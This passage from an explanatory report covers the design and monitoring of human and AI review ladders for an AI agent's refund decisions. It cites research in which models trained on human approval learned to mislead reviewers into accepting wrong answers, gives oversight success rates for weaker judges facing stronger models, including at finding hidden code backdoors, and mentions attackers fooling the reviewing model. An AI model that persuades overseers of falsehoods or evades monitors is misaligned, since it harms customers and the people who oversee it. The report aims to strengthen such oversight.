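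Paying reviewers to agree with each other makes them guess each other's votes, as with Kleros's jurors, and this can happen even when no tokens are involved. Suppose the shop hires three people to review each dispute and gives bonuses to those who most often side with the majority. If they all expect the others to confirm the second-tier model's ruling, confirming it is the safest way to earn the bonus, even for a reviewer who can see that the model is wrong. The shop should instead pay a fixed fee and judge reviewers on cases where later evidence has established the right answer.

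### Arbitrators who defer to the model

An honest reviewer with no stake in the outcome can still be a poor check on an AI system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own view, an effect called *anchoring*. And people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call *approval fatigue*.

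A ladder reduces fatigue by sending the arbitrator 15 cases a week instead of 10,000, but it also gives her less practice. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the better a machine works, the less prepared its human operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and helping them keep up their skills. The shop could have its arbitrators decide some ordinary refund requests from scratch each week.

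Overall accuracy can hide an arbitrator's deference. Suppose the second-tier model is right in 90 of the 100 cases that reach the arbitrator. If she confirms every ruling, she is right 90 percent of the time and corrects nothing. A more careful arbitrator might reverse seven of the ten wrong rulings and, by mistake, five of the 90 correct ones. She would be right 92 percent of the time, only two points more, even though she corrected most of the mistakes. A designer should therefore measure separately how often an arbitrator reverses wrong rulings and how often she reverses correct ones.

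Giving the arbitrator more information doesn't always help. In *Confirmation Bias* (2025), Gabriel Recchia and colleagues studied people evaluating answers from an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. Simple aids to oversight brought no overall advantage. In one study, showing arguments for both answers improved accuracy when the system was wrong. In the other, people became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when those answers were wrong.

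Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier, more encouraging results and concluded that the human evaluators had probably benefited from knowing things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. On an appeal ladder, a challenger can restore some of that advantage by supplying evidence the model never saw, such as the suitcase customer's delivery notice.

The simplest remedy for anchoring is to hide the second tier's ruling until the arbitrator has recorded her own answer. She can then read the model's reasons and change her mind, and the shop can count how often she does. The shop can measure the effect by showing her the ruling from the start in a random half of cases. If she reverses wrong rulings less often in that half, she is deferring to the model.

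*Blind re-review* tests whether her decisions are reliable. A second arbitrator decides a random sample of the same cases without seeing any earlier ruling. If both are right with probability a, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on yes-or-no questions with probability

2a(1 − a).

Two arbitrators who are each right 90 percent of the time will disagree in 18 percent of cases, and at 80 percent accuracy they will disagree in 32 percent. Re-reviewing three cases a week gives about 150 a year, enough to estimate an 18 percent rate to within about six percentage points. Comparing their decisions can't detect a bias the arbitrators share. If both believe shops too readily, they may agree almost every time and often be wrong.

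Written reasons can expose a shared bias, because outsiders can check them against the evidence. They also give the lower tiers a precedent, so reviewers there don't have to guess what a particular arbitrator prefers. UMA's vote produces only an outcome, so Polymarket's traders have to infer the principle behind it. But people can write convincing reasons for a decision they made on other grounds, and an arbitrator who has an AI model draft her reasons may just repeat the model's argument. She should write down the deciding fact herself before she reads the ruling. One or two sentences would usually be enough.

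### When the models are more capable than the judge

A stronger model may also learn to persuade the arbitrator of something false. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues trained models with rewards based on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to check the models' answers. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate, and people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. The models learned what reviewers would approve without being told to deceive them. A refund agent can learn which excuses an arbitrator accepts in the same way.

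How quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability grows depends on the task. Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, modelled oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent. They measured ability with *Elo ratings*, the system used in chess, in which a player rated g points below an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(g/400)).

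A player who is 400 points behind would therefore win about 9 percent of the time in an ordinary game without draws. In an oversight game, general ability may matter more or less than this. Engels and colleagues had AI models play four such games and estimated how skill at each one rises with general ability. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points:

| Game | Success rate |
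|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players hide their roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

These rates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If each of four checks works 90 percent of the time, all four work only 66 percent of the time. The rates fall further when the models at the top of the chain are stronger. Debate did much better than the other games, which supports using it to help a weak judge, but it still failed almost half the time. All the players were AI models, so the figures don't predict how a human arbitrator would perform.

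The gap also undermines the ordering of the ladder, which assumes that higher tiers are more reliable. Suppose the second-tier model is right in 95 percent of yes-or-no disputes and the arbitrator in 85 percent, with independent errors. When they disagree, the model is right 77 percent of the time:

(0.95 × 0.15) / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85) ≈ 0.77.

If the arbitrator always made the final decision in such cases, her reversals would do more harm than good. That may not be reason enough for the company to remove her, because an average can hide large differences between kinds of dispute. The model may be better at comparing dates and prices, while the arbitrator is better at judging whether a photograph is genuine. The two may also make some of the same errors, and the model's accuracy could drop suddenly if somebody learned to fool it.

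A designer can respond by separating factual questions from questions of policy. The arbitrator could send a factual disagreement to a second, independent investigation instead of overruling the model at once. She would keep the final say on what the policy ought to mean, where her authority doesn't depend on calculating better than the model. She also needs the power to stop the agent when a pattern of decisions looks wrong, even if she can't yet identify the mistake in any one of them.

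## A complete worked design, and how to tell whether it is failing

An arbitrator sees only the cases that challengers and lower tiers send up to her, so a ladder can let many errors through even when her rulings are good. A designer can find where they get through by following one day's decisions from the bottom tier to the top. Suppose a large online marketplace uses an AI agent to decide 10,000 refund requests a day. All figures for this marketplace are illustrative assumptions, and the counts are averages.

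### One day on the ladder

The agent gets 300 of its 10,000 decisions wrong. Outside firms run models that scan every decision, at $0.05 per decision. These challengers catch 80 percent of the errors, or 240, and wrongly dispute 1 percent of the correct decisions, or 97. A strong model reviews the 337 challenges for $2 each and rules correctly 90 percent of the time. Whoever loses can appeal to a human reviewer, who costs $100 per case and rules correctly 95 percent of the time. Losers appeal half of the strong model's wrong rulings and 5 percent of its right ones.

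| Step | Cases | Wrong among them | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides | 10,000 | 300 decisions | not counted |
| Challengers dispute | 337 | 240 decisions | $500 |
| The strong model rules | 337 | about 34 rulings | $674 |
| People hear appeals | about 32 | 1 or 2 rulings | $3,200 |

The ladder costs about $4,400 a day, or 44 cents per decision, before any profit for the challengers. Nearly three-quarters of that pays for people, who hear roughly one in 300 decisions.

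Once all the appeals are over, about 78 errors remain. Nobody challenged 60 of them. The strong model ruled wrongly on another 17, and nobody appealed those rulings. The human reviewers got the other one or two wrong. About five of the 78 decisions were correct before the ladder changed them.

Better challengers would help most, because most of these errors never reach a reviewer. If challengers caught 90 percent of errors, about 50 would remain. Raising the strong model's accuracy to 95 percent would leave about 70, and perfect human reviewers would leave 77.

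### Reviewers who are less accurate than the agent

The agent is right 97 percent of the time, more often than either the strong model or the people above it. If people reviewed all 10,000 decisions, they would correct 285 errors but reverse 485 correct decisions. Errors would rise from 300 to 500, and the reviews would cost the marketplace $1 million a day.

The ladder still works because challengers change the mix of cases that reviewers see. Let e be the share of those cases that are wrong and a the reviewer's accuracy. The reviewer fixes a share ea of the cases and spoils a share (1 − e)(1 − a), so review does more good than harm when

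e > 1 − a.

About 71 percent of the challenged decisions are wrong, far more than the strong model's error rate of 10 percent. About 53 percent of the appealed rulings are wrong, compared with an error rate of 5 percent for people. The strong model must also be 90 percent accurate on the errors that challengers raise, which is unlikely if it shares the agent's blind spots.

Random audits fail the test because only 3 percent of all decisions are wrong. If people reviewed 32 random decisions instead of the 32 appeals, they would fix about one error a day and introduce one or two new ones. The marketplace could avoid most of the new errors by changing an audited decision only when a second person independently agrees. The audits would still fix only about one error a day, so they are mainly useful for measuring how many errors there are.

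### When challengers miss more errors

Challengers may catch far fewer than 80 percent of errors, for example because some errors leave no trace in the files. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated AI checks on applications for food benefits in the United States. The simulation also assumed that AI would flag 80 percent of errors, but only of those visible in the case documents, so it would miss an applicant's failure to mention a job. If half of the marketplace's errors are not visible in the files, its challengers catch only 40 percent of all errors.

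They then raise 217 challenges, 120 of them against real errors. About 192 errors remain, almost two and a half times as many as before. But the ladder's records look reassuring. Challenges are down by a third, people hear 21 appeals instead of 32, and the daily cost falls to about $3,000. The strong model's reversal rate drops from 67 to 54 percent, which a manager might take as a sign that the agent has improved.

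### When an attacker floods the ladder

Suppose an attacker files 1,000 baseless challenges in one day and appeals every loss. The strong model wrongly accepts 100, which flips 100 correct decisions, and rejects the other 900. The attacker's 900 appeals go to people who can hear 60 cases a day. If the victims of the 100 flipped decisions appeal at the usual rate of one half, they add 50 more appeals.

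Ordinary appeals take up 32 of the 60 daily places, which leaves 28 for a backlog of about 950 cases. Clearing it takes about 34 days and costs $95,000. Even then, about 98 decisions that were correct before the attack are wrong. Some are flipped decisions that nobody appealed, and the rest are mostly mistakes that people made while hearing the attacker's 900 appeals.

An appeal bond of $105 would make the attacker pay for those hearings, because the attacker would lose about 855 of them and forfeit some $90,000. But the marketplace couldn't use that money to get more trained reviewers by the next morning. A limit of 25 open appeals per party would keep one attacker's appeals within the spare hearing capacity, provided the marketplace can tell which accounts belong to the same party.

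Neither measure undoes the 100 flipped decisions. During a flood, the marketplace could require a second model to confirm every reversal. If the two models' errors are independent, this would prevent about 99 wrong reversals but also block about 22 correct ones. On a normal day it would prevent only nine wrong reversals and still block 22 correct ones, so the marketplace should require the second model only during an attack.

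### Why reversal rates mislead

The reversal rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it says little about how many errors remain:

| Situation | Challenges | Reversal rate of the strong model | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 337 | 67% | 78 |
| Challengers catch 40% of errors | 217 | 54% | 192 |
| They catch 40% and wrongly dispute only 0.2% of correct decisions | 139 | 79% | 188 |
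| The agent makes 100 errors instead of 300 | 179 | 46% | 30 |
| An attacker adds 1,000 baseless challenges | 1,337 | 24% | 176 |

The reversal rate is highest when challengers miss most errors and raise only the cases they are surest of. It falls below half when the agent improves. The bond also affects the rate. If challengers judge their chances of success correctly and object only when these are above 40 percent, reviewers will reverse more than 40 percent of the challenged decisions, even if the agent is almost never wrong.

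Legal scholars have studied this problem for decades. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the cases that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes. In their model, each side estimates how the facts compare with the legal standard, and each estimate contains some error. The case goes to trial only if

Pₚ − P_d > (C − S) / J,

where Pₚ and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, C is the total cost of a trial, S the total cost of settling and J the damages.

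The two sides in a lawsuit disagree most about close cases. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, give an example in which the defendant's reading of the facts is one standard deviation less favourable to the plaintiff than the plaintiff's own. If the plaintiff thinks the case is exactly on the legal standard, the plaintiff estimates a 50 percent chance of winning, the defendant puts it at 16 percent, and a trial is likely. If both sides think the plaintiff's case is very weak, the same difference produces estimates of about 2 percent and 0.1 percent, and they settle. As the parties' predictions become more accurate, only the closest cases go to trial, and plaintiffs win about half of them whatever the legal standard is.

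Klerman and Lee find only modest support for the 50 percent prediction, but strong support for the idea that contested cases are unusual. Contested cases can be weaker or stronger than the rest. In one study of medical malpractice, 10 percent of claims involving a real error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of the others, so the tried cases were weaker on average. In thirteenth-century private prosecutions, the tried cases were stronger. Juries found 82 percent of defendants guilty in cases that went to trial, compared with 37 percent in cases the parties had tried to settle. A designer therefore can't correct a reversal rate by assuming that challengers always bring the strongest cases.

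Priest and Klein concluded that we can't infer anything about the law or the judges from win rates. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, replied that selection is only partial, so a change in the win rate can still be informative. But Gelbach (2016) showed that Priest and Klein's rule for when cases go to trial is compatible with any win rate, depending on the mix of disputes. On a ladder, a sudden change in the reversal rate is a good reason to investigate, but the rate alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

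People outside the courts make this mistake too. BenefitsPRO (2023) reported on a lawsuit over an algorithm that UnitedHealthcare allegedly used to deny care under its Medicare Advantage plans. Judges reversed about 90 percent of the denials that patients appealed to them, and the plaintiffs took this as proof of a "90% error rate", although the figure covers only the appealed denials.

Appeal and reversal rates are weak evidence of how many denials were wrong, as the 2024 figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers show. Even if every reversal was right, the share of all denials that were wrong could lie anywhere between 9 and 98 percent, because nearly nine in ten were never appealed. KFF found that appeal rates ranged from 1.6 to 19.9 percent across insurers and reversal rates from 51 to 95.5 percent, but these differences are just as hard to interpret.

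A random sample narrows the range. For the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), coding experts and physicians examined 250 denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. They estimated that 13 percent of denials were for care that met Medicare's rules. Appeals reversed only about 6 percent of all denials that year, so they corrected at most about half of these mistakes, even though patients appealed wrong denials more often than right ones, as Shavell's theory predicts.

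### Auditing the decisions nobody challenged

The marketplace has 9,663 unchallenged decisions a day, of which 60, or 0.62 percent, are wrong. A random sample of 500 would contain about three errors, or about nine if challengers caught only 40 percent of wrong decisions. The audit therefore reveals the problem that the reversal rate did not, as long as the auditors are accurate.

A single human reviewer with a 5 percent error rate isn't accurate enough, because she would also mark about 25 correct decisions as wrong. She would report 28 errors on the original ladder and 33 on the failing one, too small a difference to rely on. If a second person independently checks every reported error, the totals fall to about four on the original ladder and between nine and ten on the failing one. If the marketplace raised an alarm at eight confirmed errors, it would get a false alarm in about one audit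 in twenty and would detect the failing challengers nearly three times in four.

Such an audit takes about 530 reviews and costs $53,000, twelve times the cost of running the ladder for a day. Spread over a month, it would add about 40 percent to the daily cost.

An audit that finds no errors doesn't show that there are none. If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that n audited decisions contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report no complications. After 500 clean audits, up to 0.6 percent of the unchallenged decisions could still be wrong, which is 58 a day, close to the 60 on the original ladder. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than ten a day slip through, the marketplace would need about 2,900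 clean audits.

Spot checks can also steer the system while it runs. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, send an expert every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, and each of the others with a small probability γ. The threshold rises when a spot check finds an error and falls slightly when a routine review finds one. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that escape review differs from the chosen target by at most

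(1/η + 1/γ) / n,

where η sets the size of the adjustments and n is the expected number of errors so far. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, the limit is 20 percentage points after 300 errors and 0.7 points after 9,000. At 300 errors a day, the marketplace would need about a month for a precise guarantee, and longer if errors were rarer. The proof assumes that the expert never errs.

A small first audit can show where to look next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a pilot audit of 350 LinkedIn records that an AI model had labelled. After weighting, the audit found 22 missed records for every false positive, and misses caused an estimated 91 percent of the bias in the results. The next audits therefore went to records the model had not flagged. When an extra rule reduced the misses, the two kinds of error mattered about equally, and further audits had to cover both flagged and unflagged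 records. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends deliberately including unflagged cases of the kind a monitor is likely to miss, then weighting the results to match the normal mix of cases.

Auditors also need evidence from outside the case file. To calculate the official error rate in US food benefits, state staff take a random sample of cases each month, interview the recipients again and collect new information, as Chohlas-Wood describes. This system also has a conflict of interest that a ladder should avoid. The state employs the auditors, and from October 2027 it will have to pay part of the benefits if its error rate is 6 percent or more.

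It also matters who defines an error. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues studied the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where staff attorneys checked a random 5 to 10 percent of draft decisions. According to Medical Xpress (2019), the board reported 94 percent accuracy, but the researchers concluded that this figure was wrong. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, notes that the board itself defines the types of error it looks for and has not fully examined what causes the common ones. A marketplace that audited only whether the agent had cited the policy would miss the agent's counting mistakes.

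### Measuring with seeded errors

Seeded errors measure the challengers' catch rate with much less work than random audits, because the marketplace already knows the right answers. Suppose it plants 20 errors a day. Challengers who catch 80 percent will find 16 on average, and those who catch 40 percent will find eight. If the marketplace raises an alarm on any day when challengers find 11 or fewer, it will raise a false alarm on about 1 day in 100 when the catch rate is 80 percent, and it will detect a catch rate of 40 percent on about 94 days in 100.

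The marketplace can also track seeded errors through the final level of appeal. In the original design, about 76 of every 100 should end in a correct final decision. If challengers still catch 80 but only 60 end correctly, the reviewers or the appeal process must be at fault. To test for the opposite mistake, overturning correct decisions, the marketplace can plant baseless challenges against decisions known to be correct. The strong model should accept about one in ten of these challenges.

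The same approach works before launch. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose scoring an oversight method by how much better it rewards an agent for telling the truth than for deceiving. On a ladder with a $5 reward and a $10 bond, if the reviewer is 90 percent accurate, challenging a wrong decision earns $3.50 on average and challenging a correct one loses $8.50, so honesty is worth $12 more than deception. If the reviewer is 60 percent accurate, honesty is still worth $3 more, but an honest challenge loses $1 on average, so honest challengers would leave. A designer should therefore check both the difference and whether honest challengers make money.

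*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also advises putting a real rejection through the system to confirm that the reviewer can stop the action. For the marketplace, this means checking that a reversal changes the payment as well as the case record.

### Tracking delays, challengers and repeat reviews

Average time to finality hides long delays at the top of the ladder. If all 32 human cases took an extra 30 days, the average over 10,000 decisions would rise by only about two hours. The marketplace should track the slowest 1 percent of challenged cases and the age of the oldest open case. Averages of completed cases leave out the cases that get stuck during a flood.

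A list of who brings successful challenges shows whether the ladder depends on one firm. It can also help estimate how many errors everyone missed. Suppose one firm finds 180 real errors, a second finds 150, and 90 appear on both lists. The second firm found half of the first firm's errors. If the two search independently, the second probably found about half of all errors, so the total is about 300. Together the firms found 240, so they probably missed about 60.

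Two firms that use similar models will find more of the same errors. If they had 120 in common, the same method would put the total at 225 and the number missed at only 15, when they had actually missed 90. The marketplace should therefore compare this estimate with the results of its random audits.

Blind re-review tests whether the human reviewers are as accurate as the design assumes. Two reviewers who are each right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, should disagree in 9.5 percent of yes-or-no cases. If they disagree much more often, either they are less accurate than assumed or the policy is unclear.

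### Warning signs and repairs

Most warning signs have more than one possible cause, so the marketplace should compare at least two measures before changing the ladder.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges fall while audits find more errors among unchallenged decisions | Checking no longer pays, or the files don't show the errors | Pay challengers a retainer tied to seeded errors; give them more of the evidence |
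| Audits find more errors, but challengers still catch most seeded ones | The seeded errors are too easy or recognisable | Plant copies of real errors from recent audits |
| The reversal rate rises while challenges and the catch rate fall | The bond is too high, so challengers raise only sure cases | Lower the bond or offer some free challenges |
| The reversal rate collapses while challenges surge | One party is flooding the ladder, or AI assistants have made complaining almost free | Limit open appeals per party; raise bonds for parties that keep losing |
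| The strong model accepts many planted baseless challenges | The model is weak, or challengers have learned to fool it | Replace or retrain it; require a second model to confirm reversals until then |
| The oldest open cases keep getting older | The human tier is close to full capacity | Settle similar cases together; add reviewers; keep provisional outcomes in place |
| One firm, or several using the same model, wins most challenges | Other challengers can't make a profit or can't see the files | Recruit a challenger that uses another developer's model |
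| Human reviewers disagree in far more than 10 percent of blind re-reviews | The policy is unclear, or reviewers lack training or time | Clarify the policy for future purchases; retrain reviewers and reduce their load |
| Human reviewers rarely disagree but confirm the strong model's rulings on seeded errors | They defer to the model or share a bias | Hide the model's ruling until they have decided; bring in outside reviewers |
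| Nobody challenges anything | The threat of challenges prevents errors, or nobody is looking | Plant errors to find out which; if nobody catches them, recruit and pay new challengers |
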